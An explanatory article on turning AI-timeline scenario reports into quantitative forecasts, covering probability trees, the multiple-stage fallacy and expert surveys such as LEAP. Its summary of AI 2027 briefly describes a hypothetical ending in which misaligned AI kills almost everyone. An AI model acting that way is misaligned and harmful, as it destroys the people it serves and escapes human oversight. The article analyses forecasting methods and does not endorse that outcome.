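# Can scenario reports on short AI timelines be turned into quantitative forecasts?

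## What are scenario reports and timeline models, and why turn one into the other?

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study when it might arrive mostly write scenario reports or timeline models. A scenario report describes in words one or more courses of events that could lead to TAI. A timeline model is a calculation that turns numbers, such as how fast computing power grows, into a date or a set of probabilities over dates. Scenario reports are easier to follow, but they often lack the probabilities that readers ask for.

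One such request appeared in early 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI forecasters post. Zershaaneh Qureshi had just published *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a 140-page report for Convergence Analysis, an institute that studies AI scenarios. She described seven ways TAI could arrive by 2035 and judged each at least somewhat plausible. A commenter replied that quantitative forecasts would have made the report more informative, and that it was hard to say whether seven plausible pathways together made TAI by 2035 likely.

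Qureshi agreed that numbers would be a valuable addition. She had planned a basic model as an appendix, but her first attempt was "wildly sensitive to small changes in the values of each parameter", and she lacked the capacity to produce forecasts that felt meaningful. She did not publish the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensitivity came from how she built it or from the subject itself. She also said, as she had in the report's opening section, that the report was useful mainly as a resource for understanding the timelines debate that people could refer to and build on, and less as proof that short timelines are likely.

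### The seven pathways

Qureshi calls a timeline short if TAI arrives within ten years, meaning that the first such system exists in a laboratory by then. She leaves aside when it would spread through the economy. Most of the report examines two mechanisms that could bring TAI that soon.

Compute scaling means making AI systems more capable by training them with more computing power. The argument from compute scaling to a short timeline rests on two claims. The first is that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will keep improving mainly because they get more compute. The second is that the compute available for a single training run will grow fast enough to reach the level needed for TAI by 2035. Past trends give both claims some support. Performance has risen with training compute, which has grown for decades as chips became denser and investors spent more, while better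 algorithms got more out of each operation. Sceptics of the first claim reply that a shortage of something else, such as good training data, may hold back progress, or that language models may never become general enough. Qureshi noted that OpenAI's o-series models had already weakened the objection about generality by doing well on ARC, a benchmark on which language models had historically done poorly. Sceptics of the second claim argue that electricity, cost and chip manufacturing capacity may limit the growth of compute, and that nobody can put a firm upper bound on how much compute TAI would need.

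Recursive improvement is a feedback loop in which each improvement to AI makes it easier to improve AI further. Qureshi separates indirect loops, which run through the wider society (better AI attracts capital, which buys more compute), from direct ones, in which AI systems do the research themselves. In a direct loop, a developer runs large numbers of automated researchers in parallel, which build a more capable generation of researchers, and the cycle repeats. Whether this brings TAI by 2035 depends on how fast the loop raises capabilities, how long it lasts, when it begins and how far away TAI is then. The objections she examines concern speed and duration. Each step may be harder than the last as the easy gains run out, or large increases in inputs may yield only small gains in capability. Qureshi finds none of these objections decisive, though she thinks they cast doubt on a long run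 of exponential growth. A short timeline may not need one, because a single jump in the rate of progress might be enough, as might maintaining the current rate after compute scaling stalls.

She then generates five scenarios from a tree of four questions. Will compute scaling continue over the next ten years? If it stalls, will indirect loops restart it? Will a period of direct recursive improvement begin? If it does, will it accelerate progress or only sustain it? Two more scenarios are outside the tree because they depend on a new approach to building AI.

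| Scenario | Compute scaling | Indirect loops | Direct recursive improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight Path | Continues | Not needed | Does not begin |
| Rising Tide | Stalls | Overcome the stall | May begin, not needed |
| New Spark | Stalls | Too weak | Sustains the current rate |
| New Engine | Stalls | Too weak | Accelerates progress |
| Dual Engine | Continues | Not needed | Accelerates progress |
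| LLM Hybrid | Not the main driver | Not the main driver | Not the main driver; developers combine language models with symbolic reasoning or new learning methods |
| Intelligent Network | Not the main driver | Not the main driver | Not the main driver; many narrow systems together form a transformative one |

Each scenario's definition includes its outcome. In Straight Path, for example, scaling continues and is enough to produce TAI by 2035. New Spark also requires that AI systems already be close to TAI when the direct loop starts, but none of the four questions in the tree asks how close they are. Assigning a probability to New Spark would therefore require an estimate of that distance from another source.

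Qureshi's case for short timelines rests on there being several scenarios, and she does not single out any of the seven as especially likely. If one route stalls, another may take over, and because the scenarios start from different assumptions about scaling and the current kind of AI, no single wrong assumption rules them all out. She also thought that new evidence was increasingly favouring short timelines. These are reasons to raise one's probability of TAI by 2035. How far to raise it depends on how likely each route is and whether the routes tend to fail together. Working that out takes arithmetic that a verbal report does not contain.

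### The vocabulary of forecasts

A *scenario* is a described course of events, with or without a probability attached. Corin Katzke, who also wrote for Convergence Analysis, defines it more formally as a set of particular values for some uncertain features of the world. The economist Anton Korinek varied only one feature, the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can), which gave him three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Combining these with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine. One research team that Katzke reviews listed 14 features with a total of 47 possible values, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. Nobody can write that many stories, so a scenario report is always a selection. Qureshi has seven scenarios because of how finely she chose to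 divide the possibilities, so one can infer little about the odds from the number.

A *quantitative forecast* is a probability for an event defined well enough that someone can later check whether it happened. For example, "There is a 10% chance that US unemployment exceeds 8% in December 2030" is a quantitative forecast, but "AI could soon transform society" is not.

TAI is an awkward target in this respect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one: the first system with a given capability exists, companies build it into widely used products, and measurable effects on society begin. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, although software spreads much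 faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Qureshi's definition refers to the first stage, when the capability exists in a laboratory, but identifies that capability by the effects it could have on society. That works well enough for discussion, but a forecaster would need to replace it with something observable.

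A *timeline* is the time until a stated milestone, given as a single date or as a *distribution*, which spreads the probability over many dates. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Qureshi covers in her earlier article *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024), the combined answers gave machines a 10% chance of outdoing human workers at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Giving only the median, 2047, would leave out the 10% chance that this happens within about four years of the survey. The milestone also has to stay fixed. When the same survey asked about machines that could take over every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the median was 2116.

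A *parameter* is a number that a model takes as input, and *sensitivity* is how much the model's output changes when someone changes an input. Suppose that, in a very small timeline model, some measure of AI ability must grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, to reach a milestone. The milestone is five years away if the measure doubles every six months, and seven and a half years away if it doubles every nine months. The doubling time is a parameter, and lengthening it by three months delays the milestone by two and a half years.

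### Stories and calculations

A scenario report and a timeline model can start from the same beliefs, but the model needs more precise assumptions. A scenario writer can say that direct recursive improvement "kicks in soon" and is "strong enough", and the reader will follow. A modeler has to decide how soon and how strong, and then accept whatever date comes out. A model may still leave out most of what makes a scenario useful, such as who does what, in which order, and what people notice along the way. Neither translates directly into the other, because two quite different stories can fit the same arrival date, and one story can often shift by several years and still make sense.

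*AI 2027*, released in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the best-known attempt to publish both. In its detailed narrative, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) follows within about a year. The narrative then splits into two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down somewhat and its AI turns out to be aligned. The group also published numerical forecasts, including a timeline model that mainly extends the trend in the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete.

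The date in the title was mostly settled before the timeline model was built. Eli Lifland, one of the principal authors, explained in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group finished its forecast of computing power early and used it in the story. By the time the timeline model came, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the model served mainly to explain the group's reasoning. The year was close to the median that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when the writing began in early 2024. By publication, his median had moved somewhat later, and Lifland's own, for broadly superhuman AI, was around 2031.

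The authors agreed that 2027 was one of the most likely single years, or close to it. The most likely value is called the mode, and it can be far from the median. A forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still put most of the total probability on later years. Readers who took the title as the group's central estimate misread it, though the mistake is understandable.

The interview also helps explain why a good scenario is a poor forecast when read line by line. The authors aimed for what they thought most likely on the big questions, but they had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AI develops in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem. In his example, there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens.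 A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out every month, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is about 52%. The resulting story would be too calm, and in that respect less realistic than one with a strange event that almost certainly won't happen in exactly that form.

### What planners want from a number

"Plausible" can mean a 3% chance or a 40% chance, and people dividing money or working years between projects would act differently on the two. Convergence Analysis's *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* gives as a reason for studying timelines that the time to transformative AI should determine research priorities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives an example. It estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to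 ten years, with direct work mattering more at the short end of that range and funding more at the long end. It also estimates that other efforts to improve the future probably achieve most if automation takes more than ten years.

For a choice like that, the planner needs the distribution, especially its early part, and not just the median. Two forecasters might share a median of 2036 while one puts 30% of the probability before 2029 and the other 5%, and only the first has much reason to hurry. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the philosopher, includes remembering the point estimate but ignoring the error bars in its list of mistakes.

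Some decisions need less precision than this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes only that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including very capable AGI before the end of the decade, and concludes that a developer should have safety measures it could put in place at any time. Whether the chance of such early arrival is 10% or 30% hardly affects that conclusion, so a word like "plausible" is precise enough here.

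In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the expected timeline shifts under a different level of investment or diplomatic course. They also want planners to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. Language models largely drafted the report, and the researchers checked and revised it.

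Qureshi's seven pathways already have some of this conditional form. She suggests that the route to TAI will influence what kind of system comes first and how much warning people get. A planner could therefore use a probability for each pathway as well as the total, and would want to know how each probability changes if compute scaling stalls.

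## Do several plausible pathways add up to a likely outcome?

The commenter on Qureshi's report wondered whether seven judgments of "plausible" add up to one of "likely". Two rules of probability are enough to answer most of that question.

If at most one of two pathways can happen, they are mutually exclusive, and the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate chances. Exclusive pathways at 10% and 15% make 25%. If both can happen, plain addition counts the cases where both do twice, so the overlap has to come off once:

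P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For any number of pathways, the total cannot be lower than the chance of the likeliest one. It cannot be higher than the sum of all of them, or than 100% if the sum is larger. The total is at its lowest when the other pathways succeed only in cases where the likeliest one succeeds too, and at its highest when they overlap as little as possible. Independent pathways, where learning that one had failed would change nobody's estimate for the rest, give a total in between. For seven pathways with equal chances, the totals are:

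| Chance of each pathway | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 97% | 100% |

Since "plausible" covers all three levels, seven plausible pathways are compatible with a total of 3% and with near certainty.

Whether Qureshi's pathways overlap depends on whether "pathway" means a mechanism or a whole story. Compute scaling and direct recursive improvement are mechanisms, and both could be under way in 2032. Straight Path and Dual Engine are whole stories, and they cannot both be true, because direct improvement begins only in Dual Engine. The five scenarios from her tree exclude one another in this way, so their probabilities can be added. However, seven exclusive stories cannot each have a 40% chance, and raising the probability of one means lowering the probability of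 another or of TAI not arriving by 2035. A list of exclusive stories can also omit possibilities. If scaling continues and direct improvement begins but is too weak to speed anything up, none of the seven descriptions quite fits, so the sum of their probabilities would leave that case out.

### Does a longer list make the outcome likelier?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to TAI arriving by 2035 through continued scaling. They then split this pathway into three, according to what mattered most in keeping progress going: training data generated by AI, better algorithms, or more computing power while the system runs. The chances of the three must still sum to 20%. If the forecaster gives each one 10%, the total rises to 30% although they have learned nothing new about AI. Sometimes the exercise does reveal a route the forecaster had forgotten. The total should then rise because the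 first estimate left out that route, not because the list is longer.

The probability you get from counting pathways can depend heavily on how you list them. In an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list 20 ways for the world to reach 2043 without transformative AGI and two ways to reach it with transformative AGI. Giving all 22 equal weight makes transformative AGI 9% likely. They point out that someone who had listed two failures and 20 successes could argue just as well for 91%. They use the exercise to show that a forecast far below 50% need not be overconfident, which seems right. Their further claim that many more paths fail than succeed is less convincing, because the number of failing paths also depends on who draws up the list.

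Having many routes to an outcome is evidence that it is likely when the routes can fail separately. If seven independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But suppose all seven need the supply of chips to keep growing, which has a 50% chance, and that each route then has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 50%, and adding more routes of the same kind could not raise it above 50%.

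Qureshi's pathways share requirements. Automated researchers run on the same chips that compute scaling needs. In her report for Convergence Analysis, she writes that direct recursive improvement needs growing inputs from the indirect loops, such as reinvested capital, and would probably level off without them. The two pathways outside her tree depend less on scaling because they involve a new approach to building AI, but all seven become less likely if TAI is much harder than people expect. Having several pathways therefore raises the probability of TAI by 2035, but by less than if the seven were independent.

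### A tree with invented numbers

A forecaster who puts probabilities on the questions in a tree like Qureshi's has to deal with these overlaps. Every probability after the first is *conditional*, meaning it is the chance of an event given that certain other things have happened. The six numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that compute scaling meets no serious bottleneck before 2035, in which case TAI arrives by then with probability 0.5. If scaling does hit a bottleneck, there is a 0.3 chance that economic and other indirect feedback is strong enough to overcome it, after which TAI again has a probability of 0.5. If indirect feedback is too weak, there is a 0.5 chance that AI-driven research begins in time, and a 0.6 chance that it then produces TAI by 2035. Because the branches exclude one another, multiplying the probabilities along each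 branch and adding the results gives the total probability of TAI by 2035.

| Branch leading to TAI by 2035 | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling continues | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Scaling stalls, indirect feedback revives it | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| Scaling stalls, AI-driven research takes over | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.126 |
| Total | | 0.416 |

The two fallback branches contribute slightly more than the main one. With these inputs, a bottleneck lowers the chance of TAI from 50% to 36%. This quantifies Convergence Analysis's point that other mechanisms could take over if one route stalls.

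Raising all six inputs by ten percentage points gives a total of 0.546, and lowering them all by ten gives 0.288. So two forecasters could agree on the structure and differ by twenty points on each question, yet one would call TAI by 2035 more likely than not and the other would give it less than one chance in three. It's hard to think of evidence available today that would distinguish 0.5 from 0.6 on questions like these. The errors in the six estimates are probably related, because one person usually makes all of them, and someone who is too optimistic about scaling is probably too optimistic about automated research as well. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about six points.

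Some inputs also affect the total much more than others. Raising the chance that continued scaling produces TAI by ten points, alone, adds four points to the total. Raising the chance that scaling continues by the same amount adds only 1.4, because the tree includes other paths to TAI if scaling stalls. So this total depends less on whether scaling will stall, which Qureshi examines at length, than on whether continued scaling would produce TAI. Different inputs could change that ranking.

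The tree leaves out the two pathways based on a new approach. If they had a 5% chance of working in the cases where the tree ends without TAI, they would add about three percentage points. The tree also leaves out the possibility of a war or a strict law that halts AI development on every branch. A 10% chance of that would lower the total to 0.374.

The last number on each branch depends on an unstated assumption about how far away TAI is. If TAI is further away than the forecaster thinks, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 are all too high. The 0.6 also looks too high because AI-driven research appears in this tree only after indirect feedback has proved weak, and Qureshi thinks such research needs indirect feedback to keep going. Lowering it to 0.3 brings the total to 0.353. The tree also contains no dates. A stall in 2027 counts the same as a stall in 2034, so a planner can't use the tree to tell how much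 of the probability falls before 2030.

### Multiplying necessary steps

Someone who doubts short timelines can instead list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example for AI is the 2023 paper by Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

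To meet their demanding target, AI must by 2043 be able to do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, which they put at $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale. They break this into ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it. They also made a second set of estimates for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | Product so far | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
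| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
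| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| All steps | | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derive some of these numbers from short calculations. They count one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which suggests a 10% chance over 20 years. They assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, leaving a 5% risk. To estimate running costs, they guess that AGI will probably need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They also estimate that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. The running-cost step lowers the result more than any other, and without it the product would be 2.5%.

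They think their conclusion holds even if some of the inputs are wrong. If every software and political step were certain to succeed, the probability would still be only 4.4%, the product of their estimates for running costs, robots and production. Their overall estimate, a fraction of one percent, surprised them. They had expected something below 10% when they started, but not that low.

Qureshi's report and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper mostly address different questions, so the gap between them need not mean that either is badly wrong. Qureshi asks whether a transformative system will exist in a laboratory, whatever it costs to run and whether or not anyone has built the robots. For a milestone like that, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain could stop after one step, at 60%, or after two, at 24%, though these probabilities are for 2043 rather than 2035. They say that human-level AGI too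 expensive to replace most workers could well arrive by 2043. Their estimates also date from June 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, and rest partly on how slowly self-driving cars and walking robots had progressed by then, so they are useful today as an example of the method rather than as a current forecast.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many people distrust this way of forecasting because it can make almost anything look improbable. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver to illustrate the problem. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets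 gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

The article accepts that 2% may have been a reasonable figure in August, since Trump's success surprised many people, but it criticizes the estimates for the later stages. To estimate the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already won the first four, and judge how strong a candidate he must be to have done so. The market price was consistent with roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance at the convention. Silver probably kept relying on his August view of Trump. Forecasters can make this mistake even when they know the probabilities should be conditional, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

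Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and believe they have avoided it. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build factories faster than today's, so their estimate for chip and power production is much higher than it would be without that assumption. They also raise their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because they expect rival states and worried workers to react to AGI. Conditioning on progress toward AGI can therefore lower a forecast as well as raise it. The war estimate still looks doubtful, since it depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where companies make most of the advanced chips. Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had already expanded chip production massively. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will come near the end of the period, which leaves many years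 for something to go wrong. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower the estimated risks of derailment substantially.

Chains can also leave out alternatives. For example, robots would be unnecessary if AI could transform society through office work alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%, and doing so for robots raises the result from 0.4% to 0.7%. I think a larger omission is that the table includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck.

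A government-backed race to build AGI, or an early and expensive AGI that solves problems in chip design, could allow a world to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. The published estimates imply that about 99% of possible worlds fail at least one of the first five steps. If even 3% of those worlds still met the deadline in one of these ways, the total probability would rise to about 3.4%, more than eight times the published figure. The 3% is invented, but leaving these possibilities out amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

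They do answer part of this. They judged it unlikely that early AGI would speed up everything else, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips all helped to produce more of themselves and each still took decades to have its full effect. They also expect early AGI to be costly and unreliable. They say their steps are general enough to cover any algorithm, including neglected technical routes, and that their one strong assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips. These arguments support a small chance that early AGI or a neglected route would make up for a failed step, and the chain would be more convincing if it included that chance as a number.

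The remaining weakness is that people rarely give estimates close to 100%. Over ten steps this has a large effect:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

A forecaster might call a step "likely" at any of these three levels, yet the highest overall probability is almost 60 times the lowest. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about AI safety, considers two dozen steps. At 0.95 each, their overall probability is only 0.29, and reaching 0.9 would require 0.996 for every step. Few people would dare to write down 0.996 two dozen times, even where it was correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show some of this reluctance when they put the chance of avoiding a derailing pandemic at 90% and remark that they find it hard to have confidence approaching 100%.

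People who avoid extreme probabilities also overestimate the combined chance of alternative pathways. Someone who hesitates to go below 5% for anything that sounds possible can list 20 independent pathways and get a 64% chance that at least one occurs. Multiplying steps and combining pathways are both correct arithmetic, but both give wrong results when people avoid extreme numbers.

A commenter on the dialogue defends the method by pointing out that the chance of several events all happening equals the product of their conditional chances, so the number of stages cannot be the mistake. The mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer their 41% for 2100 as evidence that their framework can produce a high number. This shows that a chain of nine steps need not end near zero, but not whether the inputs for 2043 were too low.

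In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended his estimate of whether cryonics would work (whether people frozen after death could be revived), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious example of the fallacy. He answered that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and take full account of that when estimating later ones, and he saw this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought two examples were too few to reject the method of estimating step by step. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he thought it worked much better there than guessing the final share directly.

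That comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts of TAI. A business can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many customers reached the fourth step and how many of those went on to the fifth. There is no set of past cases to count for TAI, so the probabilities in a tree or a chain have to come from someone's judgment.

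## Can experts supply the missing probabilities?

The most direct way to put probabilities on scenarios is to ask well-informed people how likely each one is. Psychologists have studied for decades how people answer such questions, and some of their findings are discouraging for scenario reports in particular. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has asked hundreds of experts about the future of AI. Enough of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened to allow a first check of their accuracy.

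### Detail makes a story look likelier

Adding an event to a story cannot make it more probable, because everything in the longer story has to happen. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second.

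Professional forecasters made the same error about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Readers of a detailed AI scenario are in much the same position, because they rarely see the outcome on its own to compare with the full story.

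Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities. An outcome seems more probable in a story when each step leading to it is likely, as when a plan succeeds. A plan can also fail in many ways that are each unlikely, and none of them makes a convincing story, even if together they are as probable as success.

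Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, so we can't infer from the results how common it is elsewhere. Other psychologists have argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make some of the answers less foolish than they look. The error rate also depends on wording. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the questions asked for a number out of 100 men, and to 11% with both changes. Anyone collecting probabilities for AI scenarios could copy both changes by asking about each component separately and asking in how many of 100 possible futures it occurs.

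A related problem affects lists of scenarios. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more likely when its description divides it into cases, which is called the unpacking effect. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". People might be treating the list as a hint from the researchers, so Tversky and Koehler also ran a version without hints. They asked each person to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

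Unpacking the alternatives instead makes an event seem less likely. Qureshi lists seven routes to TAI, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten necessary steps, so the formats alone may push readers in opposite directions. A forecaster cannot correct for this by dividing every total by a fixed factor, because people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes sum to more than 100% and sometimes to less, as Idson, Krantz and colleagues observed in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

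In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises in which political experts on countries such as Canada and Japan thought through several possible futures in detail and judged how likely each was. The futures were mutually exclusive, but the probabilities added up to more than 1. The effect was stronger among experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but they also found it easier to imagine how each scenario might come true.

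Researchers can require an expert's probabilities to sum to 100%, and modern surveys usually do. That makes the answers consistent, but experts will still assign too much probability to a scenario that seems likelier than it is because it is vivid.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The largest attempt to get scenario probabilities from AI experts is FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in June 2025. Tetlock is one of its researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. LEAP also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

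One of the first questions gave panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. The descriptions are long, and this table shortens four of their strands:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI handles half of freelance jobs that take a person about eight hours | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
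| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells, but no revolutions | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do this in any American home as fast as most people | Do this anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

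A capability counts once some AI system has it, provided the system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. It counts even if laws or habits keep people from using it.

FRI researchers and several economists later used the same three scenarios in a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The table gives the average answers from both surveys but omits the second survey's AI experts, who also considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. The moderate figures for LEAP's experts and for the superforecasters were calculated by subtracting the other two answers from 100%.

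| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public, 2025–26 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' forecasts look fairly similar, but experts within each group disagree widely. In the later survey, the middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. Those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of the people they had invited, but could not correct for unmeasured differences.

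Rapid progress in this sense is also not quite TAI. If it happened, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Both figures are well above recent forecasts, but neither suggests a second industrial revolution. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Knowing the exact probability of rapid progress would therefore not resolve the main source of disagreement.

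Another LEAP question comes closer to TAI. It uses a scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 changes the fate of the planet. In the first wave, experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040, and the public gave it 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, or 35% for at least level 9, while superforecasters gave about 32%. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their expected level about twice as much as experts did.

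These may be the closest thing to an expert probability of TAI, but they concern effects on society by 2040. Qureshi asks instead whether a system exists in a laboratory by 2035. FRI does not plan to score the question on societal effects because it considers the levels too subjective.

By the tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute had moved on to what AI progress might bring. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress.

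### What were the experts answering?

FRI originally said that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But FRI had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If she instead expected 23% of the panel to choose it, under the same assumptions, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. Some panelists probably answered the question as written and others gave their own probability. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread it.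 Nobody can now separate the two groups, so the 23% has no clear meaning.

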